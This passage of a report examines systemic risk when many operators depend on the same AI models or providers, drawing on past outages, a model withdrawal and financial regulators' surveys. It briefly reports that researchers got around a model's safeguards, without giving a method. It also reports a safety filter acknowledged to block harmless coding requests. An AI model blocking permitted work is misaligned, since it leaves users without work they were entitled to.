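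Most of the simulated traders can act without anyone's approval. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, asset managers use AI mainly to support human decisions. Fauvrelle and Rohár say that some institutional investors are starting to use systems that decide without human oversight. Wang and Saxena report that the retail broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026. The experiments are therefore closer to those accounts than to a large pension fund.

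Human approval slows selling and gives someone a chance to object, but it helps less if staff at many firms accept similar recommendations. It may also become less effective over time. In the theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), people lose skill as they rely on AI, so cutting AI use back to its earlier level does not restore the earlier variety of judgement.

### Separating a shared model from shared news

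Investors who sell together may share a model, or they may just have read the same news. Ross and colleagues offer a way to separate these. They take the part of each trader's behaviour that the gap between price and true value does not explain, and divide its variance into a part common to users of one model (σ²_model), a part common to the whole market (σ²_market) and an individual part. If σ² is the total, the correlations between two traders are:

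same model: (σ²_model + σ²_market) / σ²

different models: σ²_market / σ²

The difference between the two correlations is the effect of sharing a model. If traders who all read the same news sold together almost as much with different models as with the same one, limiting dependence on any single model would do little for market stability.

The calculation assumes that different developers' models have no habits in common, which the benchmark results contradict. It would attribute the effect of any shared habits to the news that all traders receive. An experiment could correct for this by also giving traders different news. Any remaining similarity between traders with different models would then have to come from the models or the experiment's setup. None of these studies tests all four combinations of same or different models and same or different news in a market where trades move prices.

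Outages allow a test in real markets, because news keeps arriving while the model is unavailable. Hansen and Lee cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who used ChatGPT outages to show that investors' use of the chatbot affects their trades and market outcomes. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT makes investors trade more alike. To test that, researchers would need to compare how similar ChatGPT users' trades were before, during and after an outage, with users of other models as a control group. If the ChatGPT users' trades became less alike only during the outage, the shared model would be the likely cause. A study could still miss the effect if the outage fell on a quiet day. Qiu and Han (2026) argue that traders whose models represent the market in similar ways can make varied forecasts in calm times and converge under stress.

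## What recorded outages show about shared providers

Recorded outages show what happens when many operators lose a shared component at once, which benchmarks and simulated markets can only suggest. Of the several such failures in recent years, three left good public records. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which passes medical claims between American hospitals and insurers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted companies that rent its computers. None of the three began in a foundation model, but operators depended on these companies much as they now depend on model developers.

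| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Change Healthcare, February 2024 | AWS, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Security software on Windows computers | Clearinghouse for medical claims | Database service in one cloud region |
| Cause | Defect in an update | Ransomware | Two automatic programs interfering with each other |
| Known reach | 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals in one study, plus airlines, banks, ports and others | About 189,000 hospitals, doctors and other users | No count of customers from AWS |
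| Recovery | Hours for most hospitals, days for some | Still incomplete after six months | About 14.5 hours |
| Fallback that worked | Computers that did not run Windows | Other clearinghouses, after weeks of work | Copies of data in other regions |

### A security update that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file sent on 19 July 2024 required the software to check 21 inputs, but the software had only 20. When it tried to read a nonexistent 21st value from memory, the whole computer crashed.

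The mismatch had existed since February. Every earlier file, including the ones CrowdStrike used for testing, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. An automatic checker approved the new file because the checker was also designed for 21 inputs. A language model that checks the work of a similar model may likewise miss a mistake that both models make. Customers had no warning either, since several earlier files of the same type had worked.

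CrowdStrike sent the defective file to everyone at once. It now releases such files in stages, so that it can withdraw a defective one after the first computers crash, and lets customers choose when to install them. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file. An operator with a mixture of systems therefore kept some of them running.

The best measurements come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet-connected systems for signs of ransomware, so they could compare 19 July with ordinary days. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they detected disruption at 34% of the hospitals. Failures at the connection points through which other software reads health records rose from about six a day to 128.

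Of the 1,098 hospital services that stopped responding, 239 directly concerned patient care, such as access to medical records, scans and fetal monitors. More than half were either unrelated to care or impossible to identify. About 58% of affected hospital systems recovered within six hours, while about 8% took more than two days. Staff had to repair each computer by hand because they could not install the fix over the internet.

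The study also covered hospitals that did not use CrowdStrike's software, so the 34% is not the share of CrowdStrike's customers that failed. The researchers observed the hospitals from outside, so they could not tell whether staff had found another way to reach a system that had stopped responding. They also did not measure what happened to patients.

### A claims company that hospitals could not easily replace

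When an American hospital treats an insured patient, a clearinghouse confirms the insurance, sends the claim to the insurer and helps return the payment. Change Healthcare is the largest clearinghouse. It handles one in three patient records, according to the Office of Financial Research (2024), part of the US Treasury. On 21 February 2024, the company discovered that a ransomware gang had got in through an unprotected server, and it took its systems offline to limit the damage. Its backups were on the same network, so the attack reached them too.

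Nearly 1,000 hospitals answered a survey about two and a half weeks after the cyberattack on Change Healthcare. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) says 94% reported financial effects and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. Nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting treatment because of delays with insurers' requirements, such as prior approval. The worst-affected hospitals may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high for the country as a whole.

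Hospitals' obvious fallbacks were paper claims and another clearinghouse. Many did not have enough staff to process claims on paper, according to an interview in Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack Costing Hospitals $2 Billion a Week in Cash Flow, Report Shows*. The American Medical Association's *Change Healthcare outage leaves physician practices reeling* describes a New Jersey practice that bought a high-volume printer and sent thousands of claims by courier. After weeks of work, it connected to three other clearinghouses, but its April revenue was still about 85% of normal.

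In the hospital survey, 67% said that switching clearinghouses was difficult or very difficult. More than a third of Change Healthcare's clients had contracts that required them to use it exclusively. Some insurers accepted claims only through it, so even a hospital that had chosen a rival clearinghouse could not send claims to those insurers. Change Healthcare later waived the exclusivity terms, but new connections still took time and money.

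Much of the harm from the attack on Change Healthcare fell outside the company, which makes it an externality. S&P judged that the attack would not materially affect the credit rating of the parent company, UnitedHealth, according to the Office of Financial Research. Meanwhile, 55% of doctors in an American Medical Association survey had used personal funds to cover their practice's expenses.

### A cloud outage that outlasted its cause

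Many AWS services rely on DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases, and find it by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how DynamoDB's DNS entry for the Northern Virginia region became empty on the night of 19 October 2025.

One program wrote up-to-date lists of addresses, and three identical programs in separate groups of data centres applied them. One of the three was running unusually slowly that night and applied an old list just after another had applied the newest one. The faster program then deleted the old list during a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the database. AWS ran three copies so that it could lose one without trouble, but this failure happened because two copies interfered with each other, which could not have happened with a single copy.

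Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half. AWS's physical servers have to check in regularly with a management system, and those checks had stopped because they needed the database. When the database returned, the management system tried to reconnect all the servers at once. There were so many that early connections expired before it finished, which added more work to the queue. The system stopped making progress, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

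A backlog of network settings then developed, and new servers started before they had a working connection. Automatic health checks mistook some working equipment for faulty equipment and removed it from service, which reduced capacity for everyone until engineers turned off the automatic removal.

During the outage, servers that were already running kept running, but customers could not start new ones for hours. Some people who phoned call centres that used AWS's telephone service heard a busy tone or silence. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were slow.

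Operating in another region did not fully protect customers. For about an hour and a half, customers everywhere could not use one type of login for AWS's data warehouse, because the software checked those logins in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then stopped customers from opening support cases. Akamai, which competes with AWS, reports that some customers' written procedures for switching by hand relied on AWS controls that were also down.

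AWS describes the technical cause of the outage in detail but does not say how many banks, hospitals or utilities lost a service. InfoQ (2025) reports that most services in AWS's most popular region had problems, which suggests the outage was widespread but doesn't measure the harm.

### AI model outages have mostly been short

Failures of AI models are much less well documented. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, which tracks outages through users' complaints, lists 17 incidents with Anthropic's Claude in the year to 24 August 2026. They averaged 49 minutes and totalled just under 14 hours, slightly less than the AWS outage alone. The count is rough because people may not report a short interruption or one that stops only automated software.

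If those incidents occurred at random times and each reached every customer, 20 operators that all relied on Claude would have lost it together in about one week in four, whereas the earlier numerical example assumed a shared fault only once in a thousand weeks. But whether an interruption counts as a failure depends on how long an operator can wait. The incidents totaled 14 hours, so at most six of the 17 can have lasted longer than two hours. A bank whose AI agent sorts money-laundering alerts could probably catch up after most of them, but a service that had to approve payments within seconds could not.

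Another outage began at around midnight, US Eastern time, on 24 August. More than two hours later it was still going on, and *You're not alone* (Sharma, 2026) reported that it affected several Claude models, including Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* (Kanchwala) adds that the chatbot, the coding tools and the API for other companies' software all had problems. Anthropic restored service within about seven hours. Its status page referred to "elevated errors", a symptom rather than a cause. On 29 September Anthropic confirmed a partial outage of several services, according to *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage* (Schoon, 2026).

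A complaint-tracking site received more than 1,300 reports from the United States during the August outage. A person who cannot use a chatbot and a hospital that cannot read referrals each count as one report, so the total cannot be used to tell whether any essential service stopped. There appears to be no well-documented case so far of a model outage that seriously harmed a bank, hospital or utility. The best evidence of any effect on finance is still the research on investors' trades during ChatGPT outages.

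### A withdrawal that lasted 19 days

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted more than 30 times as long as the 17 tracked incidents combined. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an order about foreign nationals affected all customers because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Customers who used the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft also lost access, so contracts with all three would not have kept it available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies may also have to deal with a restricted model inside internal tools and automated agents.

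The timing probably limited the harm. Anthropic had released both models only three days before the order, so most customers could go back to the tools they had used the week before. A withdrawal after a year would have been harder, because some customers would have rebuilt their work around the models and dropped their older tools.

Still, about 100 cybersecurity leaders objected that the ban left defenders without an important tool (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's report, which suggests that defenders had alternatives for at least some of this work. However, Anthropic had a reason to emphasise this result, since it wanted to show that Fable posed no special danger.

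Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the Anthropic shutdown to the systemic risks of 2008, according to *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026). The comparison makes sense as a warning about relying on a few models, but the public record of those 19 days shows no losses like those of 2008.

Fable also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, which it acknowledged would block more harmless requests during routine coding. An older model, Opus 4.8, would answer the blocked requests instead. The change was a deliberate safety measure, but it meant that any customer's requests could be handled differently than before. Anthropic said it would notify users whenever the filter blocked something, which makes the change much easier to detect than a silent one. It did not say how many harmless requests the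 filter would block.

The June withdrawal and the August outage required different fallbacks. Switching to Opus 4.8 was a reasonable plan in June, but in August the company's status page initially listed that model among those with errors. An operator that had tested its plan in June could therefore have found its fallback down too in August. A model from another developer might have helped both times.

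### What a single customer would have expected

A customer that looked only at Claude's past outages would have prepared for an interruption of about an hour. It could not have used those records to predict a 19-day withdrawal, which had a legal cause rather than a technical one.

A hospital planning for the loss of its claims clearinghouse could reasonably have expected to file some claims on paper and connect to a competing clearinghouse. The hospital's own contracts might not have shown that an insurer accepted claims only through Change Healthcare. Even a hospital that already used a competitor, and so might not have listed Change Healthcare as a supplier, could lose income when the company went offline.

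Tully and colleagues note that during the CrowdStrike outage, several of the largest American laboratory companies had delays or could not process results, and emergency services in several countries also had problems. A hospital's paper procedures might have worked well inside the building, but planning on normal service from an outside laboratory would have been too optimistic.

A single assessment could also have been too pessimistic. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a hospital forced onto emergency procedures by an attack uses them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million, but most of the hospital systems that failed in the CrowdStrike outage came back the same day.

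If each of the 759 hospitals lost some service for five hours, the total would be about 160 hospital-days, equal to about seven average attacks on single hospitals. If a few hospitals took days to recover and raised the average to 12 hours, the total would equal about 16 attacks. This rough estimate treats every lost hour as equally harmful, although losing a donation page is much less serious than losing access to patients' records. It also leaves out any extra harm from so many hospitals failing on the same morning.

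### Did failing together make the harm worse?

The AWS recovery is the clearest evidence of convex consequence, where harm grows faster than the number of failures. AWS says the recovery stalled because so many servers needed reconnecting. With far fewer servers, the system could have reconnected them all before the first connections expired. However, this backlog was inside AWS, and the company did not measure whether its customers then had to compete for help with their own repairs.

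Repairs after the CrowdStrike update could have caused similar competition for technicians, because someone had to work on each computer in person. A hospital that used only its own staff would have needed about as long for repairs as if it had failed alone. Hospitals that hired outside technicians may have had to wait while those technicians helped other customers. Tully and colleagues measured how long systems were down but not how long anyone waited for a technician, so their data can't show whether such waits prolonged the outages.

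Research on ransomware shows how failures could strain mutual aid between hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) linked an attack on one hospital system to disruption at neighbouring emergency departments. It also describes the WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service and led to ambulance diversions and cancelled operations. Neighbouring hospitals can be strained even when their own computers work, so they would presumably have less room for diverted patients if their computers had failed too.

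The CrowdStrike outage disrupted some systems that hospitals use to transfer patients and their documents to other hospitals. This could plausibly have caused extra harm, but nobody has shown how many patients it affected. Researchers could test this by comparing affected hospitals whose neighbours also failed with affected hospitals whose neighbours kept working. Longer waits or worse outcomes in the first group would be direct evidence of convex harm.

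The financial evidence from Change Healthcare is less clear. The software company Kodiak Solutions estimated that the outage reduced hospitals' weekly cash flow by $1.84 billion at first and by $2.53 billion in the most recent full week as of mid-March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare attack costing hospitals $2B a week*. This shows that the harm grew over time, but not necessarily with the number of hospitals affected, because a hospital that was the only one to lose its clearinghouse might also have fallen further behind each week.

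Some of the lost income arrived later. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) reports that among hospitals that received federal emergency payments, Medicare revenue fell by an average of 66% in the first six weeks compared with a year earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency* reports that it rose above its 2023 level in April and May as delayed claims came through. A large hospital with months of cash in reserve could wait, but a small practice that had to pay staff that week might not survive the delay. The Office of Financial Research says a few practices and other medical businesses closed or had to be sold.

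Those closures do not seem to have caused further failures, and most of the financial harm from the attack seems to have been the sum of many separate losses. The Office of Financial Research notes that one hospital or practice can usually close without bringing down others, whereas the failure of a large bank can spread. A similar interruption to payments between banks could be much worse.

Because the outage hit many hospitals at once, it also brought help that a single hospital might not have received. The federal government advanced more than $3.2 billion, UnitedHealth lent $6.5 billion, and officials asked insurers to relax some of their approval rules. But the advances and loans together equaled only about 2.6% of the value of the claims that Change Healthcare normally processes in a quarter. McDill reports that 11% of hospitals received the federal payments, which exceeded most recipients'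 actual losses. More than 300 other hospitals had comparable or worse losses but received nothing, and many of these were rural or did not belong to a large hospital group.

### Wrong answers are harder to count

Public records over-represent large and obvious failures. AWS promises to publish a report when an event broadly and significantly affects customers and meets a further condition, such as a total loss of power or the failure of a significant percentage of certain requests. Smaller shared failures may therefore never be publicly reported, so a collection of published reports would make shared failures look rarer and, on average, more serious than they are.

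A model that gives wrong answers might meet none of those conditions, because it still responds to every request. Complaint trackers would also miss the problem if users believed the answers. Even a hospital that noticed a misread referral could dismiss it as an isolated error. Rules requiring operators to report incidents would help only after someone had recognised the error.

The same bias affects what researchers can learn from the CrowdStrike outage. The defect crashed computers, so people noticed it within hours. If it had instead made the security software miss a certain kind of attack, the computers would have kept running, and the scans of American hospitals would have shown nothing unusual.

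## Surveys and official assessments of dependence on a few providers

The harm from a provider's failure depends on how many operators use its service and what they use it for. Financial regulators have tried to find this out by surveying the firms they supervise. Some of the most detailed published results come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have run four surveys on AI since 2019.

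### What British firms buy from outside

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports survey responses from 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Outside companies supplied a third of these firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and about two-thirds of the uses in human resources and in risk and compliance. Foundation models accounted for 17% of all uses. The most common method, at 32%, was gradient boosting, an older technique that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. Even if outside companies had supplied every foundation model use, these would have made up only about half of all externally supplied uses.

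The successor survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported, compared with 17% for foundation models in the earlier survey. The two categories are not quite the same, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

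| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Systems that firms rate as high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| High-materiality systems supplied by third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |

"Materiality" is each firm's own rating of how much a system could affect its decisions, customers or finances. The rise from 35% to 53% is the most worrying change in the table because it concerns the systems whose loss would harm firms most. But firms also added many minor systems, so high-materiality systems from third parties fell as a share of all systems, from about 5.6% to 3.7%.

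In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that the number of high-materiality systems rose. The number supplied by third parties must therefore have grown by more than half. But the later survey also had two-thirds more respondents, so a typical firm might have no more of these systems than before. The regulators warn against comparing the two surveys directly because both the respondents and the scope changed.

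Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems in 2026, so a percentage of systems is a poor guide to a typical firm. Overall, 39% of systems were bought from outside. That would be true if the ten firms bought 20% of their systems and the rest bought 53% of theirs, or if the ten bought 60% and the rest 23%.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own, and that 81% relied instead on vendors' assurances and contracts. If 50 banks buy the same model and all trust the vendor's assurance without checking it independently, a mistake in that assurance would mislead all 50.

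### What a market share implies for joint failure

In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three outside providers of cloud services, models and data. The three most commonly listed providers in each category made up 73% of responses for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data. The share for models was 18% in 2022.

The 44% is a share of the names on these lists, not of firms. If every firm listed three model providers, each of the top three would have served 44% of firms on average, compared with 15% if every firm listed only one. The number of firms that one provider's failure would affect could therefore differ threefold for the same published figure.

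Some firms may also have named the vendor that sold them a product instead of the developer of the underlying model. Two vendors that use the same model would then count as two providers, and the survey would understate how much firms depend on a few developers.

A simple formula connects market shares to the earlier estimates of harm. Suppose each operator uses one provider, every provider has the same small probability p of failing in a given week, and the providers serve shares s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on of the operators. If harm grows with the square of the number of operators failing, and two providers almost never fail in the same week, then:

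expected harm is proportional to p × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The sum in brackets is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. If harm merely adds up, the shares are not squared and sum to 1 however the market is divided, so concentration does not affect expected harm.

A regulator cannot calculate this index from the top three providers' combined share alone. The three largest cloud providers had 79% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. If the three had equal shares, the index would be about 0.21. If one had 59% and the other two had 10% each, it would be about 0.37, and expected harm would be more than three-quarters higher.

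Spare capacity makes the difference larger. If firms that were still working could cover for up to 30% of the sector, they could cope with losing any one of the three equal providers, but not a provider that served 59%.

### Which models financial firms use

In an international survey, 76% of respondents from the financial industry used OpenAI, 57% used Google, 35% used Anthropic and 15% used DeepSeek, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). These figures imply that at least 33% used both OpenAI and Google. A firm that uses both may still be unable to replace one with the other. For example, a bank might use one for writing software and the other for drafting letters to customers, and have tested neither on the other's work.

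Evident, a company that compares banks' use of AI, found that OpenAI's technology was behind about a third of disclosed AI uses at the world's largest banks by the end of 2025, down from roughly half, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*. The comparison covers the 50 largest banks, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are gaining ground among them, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*.

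Cambridge's 76% and Evident's one-third can both be right. If a bank runs one of its 30 AI tools on OpenAI's models, the bank counts as an OpenAI user in the Cambridge survey, but only one of its 30 tools adds to OpenAI's share in Evident's count. The Cambridge figure is a better guide to how many firms would notice an OpenAI outage, and Evident's to how much of their AI would stop. Evident's figure covers only what banks choose to disclose, however, and a bank may publicise a staff assistant but not a fraud filter, since the details could help criminals.

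The shift away from OpenAI reduces the largest possible loss but may not reduce expected harm much. Suppose OpenAI had half of all uses and Anthropic and Google had a quarter each, and that all three now have a third. The index falls from 0.375 to 0.333, so expected harm under the square rule falls by only 11%. An outage at OpenAI would now stop a third of all uses instead of half, but an outage at Anthropic or Google would stop a third instead of a quarter. The shift also doesn't address mistakes that all three developers' models share.

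Regulators use the same models. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators used OpenAI, though 24% used no foundation models. A large outage could therefore slow down some supervisors as they tried to find out which banks it had affected. People who assess the risk use these tools too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti and colleagues disclose that they used Google's NotebookLM to write the first draft of the executive summary, which they then edited extensively.

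### How much important work depends on foundation models

Most respondents to these surveys use AI, but far fewer would be in serious trouble without it. In the 2024 British survey, firms rated 12% of their foundation-model uses as highly material, compared with 16% of all AI uses. Since foundation models accounted for 17% of all uses, only about 2% of uses were both foundation models and highly material. A quarter of those were in operations and IT, and 18% in retail banking.

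The Financial Stability Board similarly found in October 2025 that institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently making limited use of it in critical functions. By June 2026 the Board thought adoption had accelerated since its 2024 report. Banks were still more careful about using AI for core financial decisions, partly because they could not always explain its output, according to the Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

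In British figures from 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly for office work and writing software. While 46% had systems that could carry out actions within fixed rules, only 2% had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

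An outage in 2026 would therefore mostly have taken away help that staff could manage without for a while, and the total harm from that tends to grow only in proportion to the number of firms affected. But a tool that is a convenience on most days, such as a coding assistant, can become much harder to replace in an emergency. If every bank had to repair the same security flaw on the same day, they would all want the assistant at once.

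### What supervisors have not measured

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collect data on how widely firms use AI, usually through surveys. Most of these surveys are voluntary and irregular, and only just over half of the supervisors that collect data publish any totals. Some authorities use the EU's or OECD's definition of AI, others have their own, and a few have none. The national figures therefore cannot be combined into a reliable international one.

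Authorities know even less about whether AI makes institutions act alike. Only a limited number look for signs of correlated market movements, and a few others ask institutions to rank herding and the use of common models against other risks. A bank can easily report which model it uses, but its ranking is an informed guess because it cannot see whether its trades resemble those of its rivals. Only an authority that can see many firms' trades could check for that resemblance.

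The British survey also includes such opinions. In 2026, 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years. For AI-related cyber attacks at scale, the figures were 57% and 80%. These answers are evidence of what firms fear, and perhaps of what they will spend money on, but not estimates of how likely a joint failure is.

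Many authorities collect reports of cyber incidents and technical failures, some of which will involve AI, but the FSB notes that the AI-related events can be hard to identify. If a bank reports that a fraud system failed for two hours, the authority may not learn that the cause was a model that 30 other banks also use.

The FSB proposes indicators of four things:

- **Criticality** is how much an institution needs the service.
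- **Concentration** is how far institutions depend on the same few providers.
- **Substitutability** is how quickly and fully they could replace the service.
- **Systemic relevance** is how much the financial system as a whole would suffer without it.

Some indicators are direct measures, and others are proxies for things that authorities cannot observe. The British surveys measure criticality, with third parties supplying 53% of high-materiality systems, and concentration, with the top three cloud providers holding a 79% share. There is less evidence on substitutability, since the FSB found little in-depth evaluation of it. The Change Healthcare attack showed why substitutability matters. A supervisor could ask each bank how many days it would need to move an important system to another model, and then ask it to demonstrate this by moving one.

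Separate figures for criticality and concentration do not measure how many important systems depend on a popular provider. Suppose one developer supplies a third of all the AI that British firms buy. If it supplies the same share of their important systems, its models are behind about 18% of high-materiality systems (a third of 53%). The figure could be zero if firms use it only for office work, or 53% if they use it for all their important systems.

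To estimate the risk of joint failure, an authority would need to know which model each important system runs on, which function it supports and how long a replacement would take. Collecting this information would be more manageable for the 7% of systems that firms rate as high materiality than for every chatbot.

### How the official assessments differ

The official assessments agree that dependence on a few providers is a risk, but they give different reasons and recommend different remedies. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) named four AI-related vulnerabilities: dependence on concentrated third parties, correlated markets, cyber risk, and weaknesses in models, data and governance. In 2025 it added that cheaper open-weight models, new developers and more competition in chips could give institutions more choice, while companies that sell both models and the infrastructure to run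 them could reduce it. The FSB concluded that growing use of generative AI could lead to critical dependencies.

Cecchetti and colleagues start from the ways in which financial systems usually get into trouble. They list five:

- liquidity mismatches, such as a fund that promises cash on demand but holds assets that take time to sell
- common exposures
- interconnectedness
- lack of substitutability
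- leverage, or investing with borrowed money

They then rank 11 features of AI by how much each could worsen these problems. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, concentration among providers second and model uniformity third. The ranking has to rest on judgement because there are too few examples of AI-related crises to estimate it from data. Putting monitoring first is reasonable, given how little supervisors have measured.

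The last feature on their list is that people find AI's decisions hard to understand, so the discovery of a flaw could set off a run. If several banks were known to use the same model, news of a flaw at one could frighten customers of all the others, including banks where the flaw had done no harm.

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) pay more attention to financing. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the Financial Policy Committee warns that investment in AI is deepening connections across the financial system through complex, circular and opaque financing. It says separately that common technologies and providers also connect institutions and make operational failures more dangerous. The two points are easy to confuse because both concern "AI-related interconnections", but evidence that banks have lent to AI companies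 does not show that the banks rely on those companies' models.

The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists as risks heavy reliance on a few third-party providers, high valuations and growing debt at AI companies. These risks could combine if a large provider ran out of money. Its investors and lenders would take losses while its customers lost a service, and some banks could be in both groups.

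The ECB's review includes a longer study of AI adoption, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study warns that institutions can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks. This clearly applies to outages but less so to wrong answers. The study also calls for better data and notes that the surveys it uses are not directly comparable.

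In an August 2026 letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), called the effect of the most advanced models on cyber risk the most immediate concern, according to the FSB's summary (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Bailey also asks for resilience among critical technology providers and "other common service providers", which could include companies outside the AI business. For example, an attacker with a capable model might break into a payroll company that a hundred banks use, even if none of the banks used AI.

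A capable open-weight model gives banks an alternative to depending on a hosted service. But the Financial Policy Committee, focusing on attackers, mentions advances in open-weight models as one of the developments that are increasing cyber and operational risk. Both views can be right, since the same models are available to banks and criminals.

The assessments differ more in their recommendations than in their diagnoses. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) addresses its sound practices to individual institutions. It consulted on a draft of 12 practices in June 2026 and published the final report, which also has 12, in October, according to Lai (2026) in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. The twelfth practice in the June draft is to manage the risks of third-party AI, including concentration, supply chains and business continuity. The FSB describes the practices as a menu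 and says it does not intend to influence which technology an institution adopts. All banks could therefore follow the advice and still choose the same provider.

The draft also lets smaller and less complex institutions apply only the relevant practices or modify them. This is sensible for a single small bank, which could not afford a large bank's controls. But if 200 small banks buy the same product from one vendor, their joint failure could matter as much as a large bank's, and none of them would have had a reason to apply the full practices.

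Cecchetti and colleagues mostly propose changes to the rules for markets and institutions, such as different capital and liquidity requirements, stronger trading pauses and adjustments to central banks' emergency lending. They also want AI providers to bear some of the risk they create. Capital can absorb losses and a trading pause can interrupt a fire sale, but neither can restore a model that has stopped working. Of their main proposals, making providers share the cost comes closest to addressing the externality, because a provider that paid for joint failures would have a reason to prevent them.

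### Which claims rest on data

The best-supported claims in these assessments are about adoption. Several surveys have found that financial firms are using more AI, buying much of it from outside suppliers and relying on a few cloud companies. The size of the increase in AI use is less certain because the samples changed, but every British survey since 2022 has shown a rise.

The claim that shared models would make institutions buy and sell together has much weaker support. It relies on economic theory, simulations and comparisons with earlier episodes such as the program trading of 1987. The FSB's survey shows that few authorities have the data to test the claim.

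Warnings about a provider's failure also rely partly on analogy. According to Wraight, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that one failure can spread through the financial system when the same providers serve thousands of firms. Recorded outages of cloud and security software make his warning plausible for cloud services. Applying it to foundation models is an extrapolation, because most firms still use them for less important work and the longest withdrawal so far caused no known financial crisis. The analogy will become stronger if firms start using these models for payments and credit decisions.

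The agreement between the official bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share people and sources. Bailey chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England. The FSB's June 2026 report cites the Bank's survey when it describes how firms use AI, and Cecchetti and colleagues cite the FSB's 2024 report. If the Bank's respondents misjudged which of their systems matter, other assessments could repeat the mistake.

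### Hospitals, electricity and water

There appears to be no comparable public count of which foundation models hospitals, electricity companies and water companies depend on. Research on failures that spread between systems is also limited, and only about one in ten of the sources in Thapa and colleagues' August 2026 review concerned them.

General business surveys provide little information about dependence on a few providers. They count a water company as an AI user whether it uses AI to control its pumps or to write newsletters, and their totals do not show whose model it uses. About 20% of EU enterprises used some kind of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to Eurostat figures reported by EconoTimes. In 2024, more than a quarter of non-financial companies in Denmark and Sweden used AI, compared with fewer than 4% in Greece, Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania,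 according to Cecchetti and colleagues.

Vendors' announcements are more specific but less representative, because vendors publicise the customers they are proud of. Microsoft's list of products for utilities and the California grid operator's pilot show that some electricity companies are trying generative AI, but a pilot may never become something the control room depends on.

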